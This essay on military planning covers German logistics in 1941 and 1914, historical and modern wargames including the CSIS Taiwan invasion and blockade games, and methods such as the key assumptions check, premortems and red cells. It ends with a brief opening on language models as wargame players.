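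Both the lorries and the railways soon fell short of the plan. Megargee reports that the number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30 per cent in the first month. Losing a quarter of the lorry capacity reduces 280 km to 210 km. The troops who relaid the broad Russian track to German width had orders to keep close behind the armies, so they laid track quickly and left the signals, telephones and engine sheds for later. But steam engines worked back and forth between sheds roughly 80 km apart, and retreating Soviet railwaymen had wrecked the sheds. By February 1942 at least 70 per cent of the German engines were out of service. A simpler failure was that the central army group's transport officer did not realise until August that he needed people to unload the trains if he was to receive 24 a day.

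### What the army did with the warnings

The German army wargamed the invasion of the Soviet Union several times, so the popular story that Hitler banned such games to prevent anyone from showing him it would fail is false. Vego lists a series that General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, ran at army headquarters in late November and early December 1940, followed by another on 13–14 December. From 17 to 20 December General Eduard Wagner, who was responsible for supply, ran a game on how to support about three million men, 600,000 horses and 650,000 motor vehicles up to 500 miles from their starting points. In February 1941 Halder directed a game for the southern army group. The army groups then held their own games.

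In these games, Paulus's players concluded that the armies would need to halt for three weeks to build up supplies before going on to Moscow. They also warned that the German forces would be too weak if they had not broken Soviet resistance by the time they reached a line from Kiev through Minsk to Lake Peipus. *The German Campaign in Russia* (Department of the Army, 1955) explains that the theatre widens like a funnel towards the east, so the same divisions would have to cover more ground as they advanced.

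The staff planned for the halt but did not act on the larger problem. In mid-December 1940, a conference of senior staff officers still concluded that the Soviet Union would lose within eight to ten weeks. Megargee gives the generals' estimate as eleven to fourteen weeks, including the halt, and says stocks of men, equipment and munitions were barely enough even for that. Fourteen weeks from 22 June 1941 ends in late September, but the fighting in front of Moscow was still going on that December.

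Hitler does deserve blame for one decision, his refusal to approve special winter clothing. Halder and Paulus saw that the troops would need it, but it required more raw materials and therefore Hitler's approval. Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander, raised the matter with Hitler, who dismissed it because he expected the campaign to be over before winter. Hitler also received an economic survey that named transport as a condition for profiting from the conquest, but he changed nothing important.

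Most of the other warnings seem not to have reached Hitler. In *The Crucial Role of the Operational Artist*, Ruppelt (2017), a German army officer, blames Halder in particular for neither changing the plan nor confronting Hitler with the risks after the games revealed problems with distance, supply, maintenance and the ratio of forces. Ruppelt also cautions that German generals tried after the war to persuade American readers that Hitler alone was responsible for the outcome. A story that he forbade the games would have supported that claim.

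The same general staff had planned carefully before the attack on France in 1940. It tested how long armoured units would need to get through the hills of the Ardennes, and marked the capacity of roads and parking places on maps so that officers could see where each column would be at any time. In Russia, the weak point in calculating the supplies required was the number of days. Wagner's staff could calculate what three million men would use in a week, but not how many weeks the Red Army would go on fighting, so they took that figure from the generals. Players in the February game predicted that the Germans would destroy 240 Soviet divisions and that 60 would be left. The Germans destroyed 248, but then faced another 220.

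### The Schlieffen Plan

An earlier German plan also relied on a quick victory. Field Marshal Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906, planned to defeat France by sending most of the German army in a wide sweep through Belgium. He rehearsed the plan from 1897 in war games, which routinely ended with the French army surrounded.

Van Creveld thinks Schlieffen understood the supply difficulties but made no systematic effort to solve them. His successor, the younger Moltke, took them more seriously. When the armies marched in August 1914, the railheads fell behind, and the troops and horses lived largely off the country. Van Creveld does not blame supply for the German defeat on the Marne that September, but he argues that even if the Germans had won, exhaustion, lack of fodder and the distance to the railheads would soon have stopped them.

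One answer to van Creveld is that the Germans expected to outrun their supplies. In Davie's account of the system they used between 1866 and 1914, soldiers carried concentrated food, wagons followed with more supplies, and the army requisitioned the rest from towns. It could advance this way for over three weeks, and its supply trains would catch up after the decisive battle. By that standard, Schlieffen was less careless than he looks. But this defence works only if the decisive battle comes on time and the Germans win it, so it doesn't really answer van Creveld's point about what would have happened next.

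Another critic, John Lynn, who edited *Feeding Mars* (1993), disputed van Creveld's account of how earlier armies fed themselves. Davie (2024) complains that many writers assume all armies are supplied by convoys from distant depots, as the German army was in van Creveld's account of 1941. The Soviet army organised its supply differently, sending most of its ammunition and fuel to attacking fronts while quiet ones went short. A planner who applies a German formula to another army may therefore get a wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

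### The Sandhurst game

In 1974 the *Daily Telegraph* and Paddy Griffith, a historian at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, staged a game of the German invasion of Britain that Hitler had planned for September 1940. They used both sides' known plans and the Admiralty's weather records. British and German officers played from separate command rooms, and three umpires from each country ruled on the results. The German umpires included Adolf Galland, who had flown fighters in the Battle of Britain.

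In the game, elements of ten German divisions, perhaps 90,000 men, got ashore, according to an account quoted in PJ Media's *Sea Lion '73* (2015). A second landing was to bring tanks, heavy artillery and supplies. British destroyers intercepted it at dawn on 24 September, and the troops already in England ran short of ammunition. The umpires all agreed that the invasion was a devastating defeat for Germany (Wikipedia, *Operation Sea Lion (wargame)*).

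It is less clear how supply was calculated in the game. A critic in the forum thread *Operation Sea Lion* asks what model was used, and why German supply failed so badly within 48 hours, before the Royal Navy had intervened. The widely copied summary of the game doesn't include the calculation. According to an introduction to *Operation Sea Lion (1974 Sandhurst Wargame)*, the summary also differs in places from the newspaper's own report of May 1974 and from Griffith's later notes. The details rest on the umpires' judgement, but the general result is plausible, because an army across a sea that the enemy's navy can enter needs a safe crossing every few days, and the Germans could hardly count on even one.

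In the summer of 1940, General Ernst Busch of the German Sixteenth Army held a planning game to rehearse the planned invasion of England with his division commanders, their supply officers and the commandants of the ports. They found that the harbours between the Scheldt and the Somme were very small for the number of barges and freighters that had to load there.

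## Checking assumptions and appointing a red cell

The German supply calculations for the Soviet campaign assumed, as the generals believed, that it would be short, and calculations about lorries could not test that belief. A key assumption is a belief that would change or defeat the plan if it turned out to be false. Planners often overlook their key assumptions because people seldom mention a belief that everyone around them shares.

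### The key assumptions check

US intelligence analysts look for such beliefs with a procedure called the key assumptions check. It appears in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide to working with incomplete and ambiguous information, and has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every belief, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgement to hold.
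3. Ask of each belief why it must be true, and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep only the beliefs that the judgement can't do without, and work out what would show each one to be false.

The *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a US Army school, gives further questions for the third step. Could the belief have been true once but be false now? If it is wrong, how much of the judgement fails too? Analysts can then sort the remaining beliefs into supported, uncertain and unsupported, three categories that IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* takes from a textbook by Beebe and Pherson. A belief that holds only under certain conditions counts as uncertain.

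*Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, applies it to the 2002 sniper shootings around Washington. Investigators were looking for a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The summary goes through that description one belief at a time. It rates "male" and "alone" as highly likely but not certain. It rates the belief that he was white as likely, but says it was risky to rule out everyone else. A credible witness had seen a white van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 of them. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The check would not have identified him, and it would still have rated "alone" as highly likely, but an officer who had seen the list would have had less reason to wave a blue car through a roadblock.

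### The German estimate of the Red Army

The same steps apply to the German generals' judgement, in December 1940, that the Soviet Union would lose within about ten weeks. The sorting below is a reconstruction based on what a German staff officer could have known at the time.

| Belief | Why it must be true | What would make it false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| German troops can beat Soviet divisions in battle | The plan has no other way to win | Much heavier losses than in France | Supported |
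| The Red Army will fight near the border | Lorries can't supply the whole force beyond about 300 km | A retreat into the interior, as in 1812 | Uncertain |
| Railways will reopen behind the armies in time | The second stage needs new depots | Slow track work, wrecked engine sheds | Uncertain |
| The Red Army can't replace the divisions it loses | Otherwise each victory leaves another army to fight | Many trained reservists, factories out of German reach | Unsupported |
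| The Soviet government will give up once its main armies are gone | A defeat ends a war only if the loser accepts it | A government that moves east and carries on | Unsupported |

The belief about replacements did the most damage, because the Soviet Union kept raising new divisions. The Germans were right about their ability to win battles, which was the belief they had the most evidence for and probably discussed most.

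In UFMCS's method for choosing which belief to examine first, the team numbers the beliefs, draws a line between any two where one depends on the other, and starts with the one that has the most lines. Here that would probably be the belief about replacements. If the Red Army could replace its losses, the campaign would last longer, so the Germans would need more shells, lorries and men, as well as winter clothing.

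These beliefs are easy to sort correctly eighty years later. An officer in 1940 might have marked the belief about replacements as supported, pointing to the Red Army's poor performance against Finland the winter before. Asking "why must it be true?" is useful here because the answer requires a different sort of evidence. The Finnish war showed how badly Soviet divisions could fight, but it had little bearing on how many more the Soviet Union could raise.

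Analysts can also leave an assumption off the list because the question already contains it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's, gives the example "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" An analyst can name a site or say he doesn't know, but he has to reject the question to suggest that there may be no weapons. The agency recommends restating a question in several ways, including as its opposite, and estimates that this takes a practised analyst five to ten minutes.

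### The premortem

People who have just finished a plan tend to believe in it, which makes them poor judges of its assumptions. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, devised the premortem to address this problem. It is an exercise in which the leader announces that the plan has failed and the team has to explain why.

In UFMCS's version, everyone first spends several minutes alone writing down causes of the failure. The leader then goes round the room, taking one cause from each person until the lists run out. Nobody may comment, groan or roll their eyes. Afterwards the team decides how to deal with each cause and names a person responsible for changing the plan. UFMCS recommends doing this before the staff wargame.

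Having each person write alone matters because somebody often knows about the fault already. In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, a project to build software for planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent participant said that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it. At Hallow, an engineer might likewise know that the bridge carries one vehicle a minute but not want to interrupt the brigade commander to say so.

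Advocates of the premortem often quote a figure of 30 per cent, which comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than those who imagined that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were good. Collins shows that Klein's 2007 article misreported this result as a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

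Later experiments came closer to real planning. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident. Gallop and Bischoff used a better measure in a study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse, and a panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

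*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), a master's thesis, reports the test of the premortem closest to military use. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on their original plan, and took no longer. The result is encouraging but hardly conclusive, because fifty-two cadets make only a handful of teams.

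Other results are less favourable. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again lowered their confidence, but it also led them to blame their imagined failures on luck, the weather and other things outside their control. They did no more to improve their results than anyone else. They worked alone, mostly on matters they could do little about, so a staff planning a bridge may behave differently.

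But Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, saw something similar among people who could change their plans. Ten teams making computer games listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their project might fail, and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Premortems seem to help people find faults, but it is harder to get people to give up part of a plan they like. That is a good reason to follow UFMCS and make someone responsible for each fix.

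### Structured techniques in intelligence work

US agencies adopted these techniques much more widely after they misjudged Iraq's weapons. In May 2004, the CIA took all its analysts and their managers off normal work for a compulsory half-day on the basics of analysis, according to its *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004). It is less clear whether the techniques made the analysis more accurate.

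Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in the RAND review *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, looked at three small samples of finished intelligence. Eighteen of the 63 papers made clear use of a structured technique: six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 National Intelligence Council papers, and eight of 20 from a mixed set by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The reviewers thought that these 18 papers considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. In one CIA paper, analysts identified the four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement and examined the evidence for and against each.

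These were the reviewers' opinions of the papers, and the reviewers did not compare any forecast with what later happened. Analysts chose when to use the techniques, and many thought them too slow for short deadlines. The better papers may have been better simply because analysts had more time to write them.

Controlled experiments avoid that problem, and Artner and colleagues summarise several. The best-known technique they cover is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the plausible explanations, compares every piece of evidence with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, the technique reduced that bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. In an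 earlier study, military analysts took part in two experiments on structured hypothesis testing, and accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly at all in the other.

Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will occur. That is a fair answer, but it means nobody should cite a set of scenarios as evidence that one of them is likely.

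Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that any particular technique corrects the error it is meant to. For a planner, the case for the key assumptions check is therefore mostly practical. It takes an hour or two and produces a list that other people can inspect. Someone who disagrees with the German estimate can point to the fourth row of the table and ask for the number of Soviet reservists.

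### Three different jobs for a red cell

In both the key assumptions check and the premortem, the people who wrote the plan also criticize it. Commanders can instead give that job to a red cell, also called a red team. The name covers quite different kinds of work. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, defines it to include simulations, "vulnerability probes" and alternative analysis, and Oren (2026) uses his definition in *Maximize Your Returns*.

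In a simulation, the cell *plays the enemy*. At Hallow, an officer might play the commander on the ridge and decide where to aim the guns, knowing only what that commander would know. This can show that the crossing depends on the enemy doing something foolish. It is unlikely to reveal that the bridge is too small, because the officer is focused on what the enemy would do from the ridge.

In alternative analysis, the cell argues the opposite case. If the brigade expects to surprise the enemy, a critic sets out to prove that the enemy already knows. UFMCS instructs this devil's advocate to go back to the evidence the planners had, especially what they ignored, then look for new evidence, and finally try to disprove the original belief. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which this did not lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident. This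 may be because everyone knows the critic is only doing a job. Planners who have sat through the criticism may also feel that they have dealt with the objections.

In a probe, the cell attacks a real system. Someone might telephone the brigade's headquarters, pretend to be from the division, and ask what time the bridge opens. If a clerk answers the question, nobody can dismiss the result as opinion. But the result covers only one headquarters and one trick. If the clerk refuses, another trick may still work.

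A sponsor who says his plan has been through "red teaming" could mean any of these. Trying to break into the computers that hold a plan doesn't test whether the plan would work, and neither does a clever enemy player who never sees the supply tables.

### Mirror-imaging

A red cell can play the enemy only as well as it understands him. Artner and colleagues define mirror-imaging as the tendency to assume that foreign leaders would behave much as one's own would in similar circumstances. This error is easy to make in a staff wargame, because the intelligence officer who plays the enemy comes from the same army and had the same schooling as the officers he plays against. He may know every weapon the enemy has and still use them as his own army would.

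UFMCS teaches a remedy called "four ways of seeing," in which the team writes down how each side sees itself and the other. Oren illustrates it with the deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton to threaten the Pas-de-Calais. The planners had to know what the Germans expected the Allies to do, which differed from what a sensible Allied general would do. They used false radio traffic, dummy equipment and press stories to confirm that expectation, and German troops stayed near Calais after the landings had begun. The planners had never heard of red teaming, so the case supports the idea behind the method more than the method itself.

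A staff may not discover that its picture of the enemy is wrong until the fighting starts. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, remarked that the enemy was not exactly the one his side had wargamed against. Oren argues that red teams could have prevented the mistake. Perhaps they could, but a red team drawn from the same headquarters might well have imagined the same enemy.

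### Independence, access and reporting line

Whoever sets up a red cell has to decide who will sit on it, what they may see and whom they will report to. Outsiders have less to lose by objecting, but they may not know practical details such as how long it takes to build a bridge. Officers from the planning staff know these details, but may be reluctant to criticize a plan when their superiors on that staff write their performance reports. One solution is to borrow people from another unit and let them return to it afterwards.

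Access can make up for some of a red cell's lack of knowledge. If the cell receives only a briefing, it can criticise only what the briefing contains. At Hallow, the briefing would be the one-sentence version of the plan, in which nobody could find a fault. The cell needs the nine steps, the vehicle counts and permission to telephone the engineers.

A red cell's reporting line determines whether its findings reach anyone who can act on them. In Britain, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge advises the defence secretary directly, as Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) explains, so it does not need approval from the officials whose policies it criticises. In 1940, Paulus had no similar way to get the warnings from his wargames past Halder, whose plan they concerned.

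The CIA's Red Cell was a compromise between independence from the agency and access to its secrets. George Tenet, the CIA's director, set it up just after the attacks of September 2001 to produce unconventional analysis for senior officials. It mostly wrote short memos arguing alternative cases. In one from February 2010, which WikiLeaks later published, the cell considered what would follow if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. An analyst who covers a single country would have had little reason to write that. The cell's members did not answer to the agency's regional desks, but they still worked for the CIA and probably shared some of its habits of thought.

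Military handbooks have recently moved away from separate cells. The third edition of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Red Teaming Handbook*, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2021, is mainly for anyone who has to solve problems and make decisions. Formal red teams are no longer its central theme, according to the official announcement, *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021). Teaching the techniques more widely means more plans get some criticism, but planners who criticise their own plans have no independence, however good their technique.

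The US Army has lost much of its capacity to train red teamers. According to Oren, it withdrew funding from UFMCS in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other things. In September 2024 he could find only 235 posts for qualified red teamers across the regular Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. Existing red teams in the US forces are mostly in intelligence sections, and their members typically have no training in the methods. Oren wants a trained red teamer on the staff of every unit down to the battalion. His evidence that this would improve results is thin, mainly historical examples and interviews. His account of where the teams now sit is still a useful warning, because a cell in the intelligence section is well placed to play the enemy but not to tell the operations staff that they are short of bridges.

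### How a red cell loses its effect

A red cell can become useless without anyone intending it, often because it joins the planning too late. Oren complains that US Army doctrine brings red teams into planning only at certain points, chiefly the wargame, after the staff has written its courses of action. If the commander has also announced his choice, the cell can do little more than suggest better wording.

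The plan's author can also narrow what the cell is asked to examine. A cell at Hallow might be allowed to criticise the order in which vehicles cross, but not the decision to use one bridge. Its report would be accurate, and everyone could truthfully say that a red cell had examined the crossing. In a game, the organisers can restrict the cell's moves instead. During the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, they sent orders to the red force through its commander's own chief of staff (Zenko, 2015, *Millennium Challenge*). A sponsor who dislikes a report can also choose not to reply to it.

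An outsider usually can't watch any of this, but can learn a good deal from dates and documents. If the cell's report is dated after the commander's decision, it did not inform the decision. Comparing the plan from before the report with the plan from after it will show whether the cell changed a quantity, a date or a unit, or only the wording. It also helps to ask the head of the cell, rather than the sponsor, which objection was the most serious and what happened to it. "They added a second bridge" is a good answer. So is "the commander refused, and signed a note accepting the risk", because a commander is entitled to disagree with his critics. If the head of the cell doesn't know what happened, probably nobody with the power to change the plan considered the objection.

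## Designing and running a wargame

In a wargame, a plan's critics command forces of their own and the planners have to respond, whereas a red cell can object to a plan without showing what would follow if the objection were right. How much anyone learns from a wargame depends largely on choices the designer makes before the players arrive.

Outsiders can rarely examine those choices, because official games are mostly classified and companies seldom reveal the calculations behind commercial ones. One exception is the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) explains the game's design at length.

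### A question that a game can answer

*The First Battle of the Next War* examines whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would succeed in 2026, which variables would most affect the outcome, and what each side would lose. A game suits these questions because the answers depend on how two opponents use their forces against each other over several weeks. A game could not show whether Taiwan would surrender at once, since there would then be no fighting to simulate, or whether defending Taiwan is worth the losses.

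Some questions can be answered by calculation, without players. The designers calculated that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan, and they are careful not to call this a result of the game.

The question also determines what kind of game to build. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used games as experiments, varying whether the enemy shot down a drone or a manned aircraft and comparing the players' discussions. A teaching game should give officers hard decisions, and a commercial one should give both sides a chance of winning. An analytical game may have to leave one side with almost no chance. Cancian and colleagues think problems arise when someone uses a game for a purpose it wasn't designed for, such as citing a teaching game as evidence about a war.

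### Scenario, players and turns

A scenario fixes an assumption for every important variable. In the CSIS base scenario, which uses the most likely value of each, China starts to mobilise 30 days before the invasion and the United States 14 days before. American forces fight from the start. Japan lets them operate from US bases in Japan, and joins the war if China attacks Japanese territory. Taiwan resists. The designers allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. A cyberattack could therefore cut the power at some Chinese ports and reduce their capacity by 20 per cent for one turn, but no player could black out eastern China.

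The designer must also decide what the players know. Hiding each side's moves, as Reisswitz did, takes time. Putting everyone around one open map is quicker, but it gives both commanders perfect reconnaissance. Long turns also withhold information, because players must commit themselves for longer before seeing any results.

Each turn of the CSIS game represented three and a half days, so that one day of play could cover several weeks of fighting. Longer sessions would have made it impractical to repeat the game 24 times. This pace meant giving up some detail, so players moved squadrons instead of single aircraft and couldn't change their orders for a turn's second day after seeing what happened on the first. A ship at 30 knots can travel more than 4,600 km in one turn, far enough to cross the whole map, so the designers had to resolve moves in a fixed order that gave the enemy a chance to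 react.

Shorter turns can bias a wargame's results by limiting how much of the war it covers. Many games about a war between the United States and China cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest because few reinforcements have arrived.

A game's own staff play quickly and make few blunders, but they tend to settle on a few favourite strategies. Outsiders try ideas that did not occur to the staff, most of them worse and a few better. CSIS gave each outside team a staff member to turn its intentions into moves. Some players with Pacific experience pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, and the designers changed the starting forces to match. This made the game more accurate, but meant that later plays differed slightly from earlier ones.

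### Deciding what happens

In rigid adjudication, written rules and usually dice decide the result of a move. In free adjudication an umpire decides. Semi-rigid forms combine the two, and CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from a US defence information centre, places all three on a scale according to how much the referees contribute and how much the game system does. In practice they compare roughly as follows:

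| | Rigid | Free | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow by hand, fast by computer | Fast | Fast for routine events, slower when umpires confer |
| Transparency | High if players can read the rules | Low unless umpires explain themselves | Depends on whether umpires record when they overrule |
| Bias | In the numbers, and the same in every play | In the umpires' opinions, and may vary between plays | From both, though each can expose the other |

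Cancian and colleagues preferred rules to judgement. They based the rules on history where there was a good parallel, for example using Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands for the Chinese landings. Historical rates already include friction, because the armies that produced them got lost and had breakdowns. For newer weapons, the designers multiplied the chances of success at each step in an attack, which leaves friction out unless someone adds it.

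Their rule for supersonic missiles fired at warships mostly uses the second method. They assumed that 15 per cent of the missiles malfunction. The ships fire two interceptors at each of the rest, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so at least one hits 91 per cent of the time. Jamming and last-ditch defences are 70 per cent effective, and 10 per cent of missiles miss anyway. They then added a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake by each side, and turned the result into a table for a salvo of 25 missiles. An umpire rolls a 20-sided die for each salvo. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 one hit, 14 to 17 two and 18 or 19 three, while a 20 destroys the whole group of ships. In their demonstration, Chinese bombers fire four salvoes at three American warships. The umpire rolls 13, 3, 15 and 2, so each ship is hit once and the group is out of action.

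Because the rule is public, anyone can check it, which would be impossible if an umpire had simply announced the number of hits. It appears to contain an error. If the last-ditch defences stop 70 per cent of the missiles that reach them, a salvo should score no hits nearly 60 per cent of the time, but the table gives 30 per cent. The table fits much better if 70 per cent of those missiles get through, which would make ships on both sides more than twice as easy to hit as the stated assumptions imply. The error may have made the game more realistic, since missiles fired at alert, defended ships since 1967 have hit 27 per cent of the time.

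Rigid rules can also be precise but wrong. In *Assassin's Mace*, a game that American war colleges use for teaching, an attack by a modern fighter has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its opponent. Cancian and colleagues note that air forces have lost under 1 per cent of aircraft per sortie in most conflicts, and about 2 per cent in the Battle of Britain. Computers make such errors harder to notice. According to opanalytics.ca, a combat simulation resembles the old rigid Kriegsspiel, except that the rules are hidden in the software and players see only the screen. A computer can also calculate results in far more detail, which CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication* calls both a curse and a blessing.

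Free adjudication handles the unexpected better, and few games do without it entirely. The CSIS umpires had to use judgement when players did something plausible that the rules did not cover. Most plays ended before the campaign did, so the staff also judged who was winning.

### Why designers repeat a game

In one play of the CSIS game, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the entire invasion fleet in the first turn. Others who played China did much better with the same forces. If CSIS had played only once, it might have reported that an invasion was hopeless. The result of a single play depends on the players' choices and the dice as well as the scenario, so it shows only one of the many ways a war could go.

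Designers therefore repeat the same game to see how much the results vary, then change one condition at a time to see its effect. CSIS played its base scenario three times, and American aircraft losses ranged from 168 to 372. It then played four games with one change to that scenario: the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile, could not hit moving ships. The United States has thousands of these missiles, but it is unclear from public sources whether they can hit moving ships.

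Nobody can test every combination this way. The designers identified 25 uncertain variables, and even two values for each would produce 2^25 scenarios, or more than 33.5 million. In most of their remaining plays, they changed several conditions at once.

They also warn against reading too much into a difference between two plays. Suppose Taiwan's army is less competent in one play than in another, and the Americans also use up their missiles faster. One team may simply have preferred to shoot early, whatever the army's competence. Each scenario is played too few times to measure which variables matter, so the designers rely on informed judgement.

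### The invasion of Taiwan

The 24 plays produced these results, with average losses where there was more than one play:

| Scenario | Plays | Outcome | US aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese aircraft lost | Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning that way | 270 | 17 | 155 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | 18 | Mostly stalemates, no Chinese victory | 484 | 14 | 327 | 113 |
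| Optimistic | 1 | Chinese defeat | 200 | 8 | 18 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory | – | – | 240 | 34 |
| Japan neutral, no anti-ship JASSM-ER | 1 | Chinese victory | Not given | 62, including 15 submarines | Not given | Two-thirds of the landing fleet |

The number of plays comes from the list in the report's appendix. The results chapter lists 19 pessimistic plays and two optimistic ones, which would bring the total to 26.

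In the base scenario Chinese troops always got ashore, but they could not stay supplied. By the end about 30,000 of them held 7 per cent of the island. At least 90 per cent of their landing ships had sunk, and supplies came only by air. China's best chance was to capture a port or airfield before the fleet was gone, and keep it working. The players in the Sandhurst game had faced the same difficulty in the English Channel.

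The defenders also suffered heavy losses. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base play, and Japan lost an average of 112 aircraft and 26 ships. About 90 per cent of the allied aircraft losses happened on the ground, so better fighters would have helped less than more shelters and airfields. American forces fired their whole stock of about 450 specialised long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* puts the dead and missing at 3,200 American troops and 10,000 Chinese.

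Cancian and colleagues concluded that a Chinese invasion would probably fail if Taiwan resists and the United States joins within days, can fight from its bases in Japan, and has enough long-range anti-ship missiles. When Taiwan fought alone in the wargame, Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace in ten weeks.

One objection is that the designers used no classified data. They answer that secret figures can be worse than public ones because fewer people check them. Classified tests of the AIM-9J missile predicted a 92 per cent hit rate before the US Air Force sent it to Vietnam, where it hit 13 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to distrust test results, but it applies equally to the public ones behind some of the game's rules.

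Another objection is that the Pentagon's classified games reportedly turn out much worse for the United States. The designers suggest several reasons. Some of those games are meant to expose American weaknesses, and many stop after a few days. Umpires often decide results by judgement and may credit China with abilities it has not shown. These explanations are plausible, but the designers had to infer them from public descriptions, since they could not cite the games in detail.

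The most serious doubts are about the game's political assumptions. In the base scenario, the United States enters the war automatically and Taiwan cannot surrender. The designers say this isolates the military question, and they also played versions in which American help came late or not at all. Their finding that the defence succeeds in "most scenarios" depends on which scenarios they chose to play, so it is not an estimate of how likely the defence is to succeed.

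### The blockade of Taiwan

CSIS has since extended the series with a game about nuclear weapons, *Confronting Armageddon*, which is listed on its *Wargaming and Scenarios* page. A study of a Chinese blockade followed in July 2025. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, describes the blockade study as the third project in the series, which by then had run to more than 70 plays.

A blockade takes longer to work than an invasion, so players made decisions once a week for up to 20 weeks. The designers linked three calculations: which merchant ships would be available, how much of their cargo would get through, and how that cargo would affect Taiwan's economy. They first calculated that if nothing arrived, natural gas would run out in about 10 days, coal in 7 weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Food was not a problem, because Taiwan grows some of its own, keeps large stocks and needs few ships to import the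 rest.

Electricity was therefore the weak point. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) explains that once the coal was gone, output fell to about 20 per cent of normal, enough only for emergency services. It also gives calculations for two alternatives in week eight. Taiwan still had 80 per cent of its electricity with larger stocks and other preparations, but only 20 per cent with a greener supply that relied on imported gas instead of coal and nuclear power. Aircraft could not fill the gap. Taiwan News reports that an airlift would take more than 800 planes a day and deliver only bare necessities.

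The designers gave each side four levels of escalation. China's ran from coast guards boarding ships to attacks on American and Japanese bases. In 21 games, they fixed both sides' levels in advance to see who would gain at each one. They also varied conditions such as whether Taiwan's infrastructure was better protected, whether there were more cargo ships and whether Japan fought (Defense News, *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns*, 2025). The other five games were free play.

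Taiwan could beat China's coast guard without help, but when China used submarines and mines, it destroyed 40 per cent of the ships heading for the island. American convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, but with heavy losses. In one game with fixed levels, electricity fell to 35 per cent before convoys restored it, and the defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

The free-play games, unlike the others, could show how players who don't want a wider war can end up in one. Most teams were reluctant to escalate, but they answered what they took to be escalation with small steps of their own. In two of the five games this led to general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

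At the launch, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, argued that China might call its action a quarantine, a matter of domestic law enforcement and so not an act of war. The game's lowest level covers boarding ships on such a pretext, but the designers left out the legal and diplomatic dispute. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, doubted that the United States could easily build a coalition, since even Japan might not feel directly threatened. The game varies whether Japan fights, but this only partly answers her doubt. In the convoy game that CSIS described at the launch, cargo changed ships in Japan and travelled through Japanese waters, which required Japan's cooperation even if Japan did not fight.

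### Language models as players, umpires and scenario writers

Bringing experts together for 24 games is slow. A single language model can play thousands of times, but the results are mostly evidence about that model.

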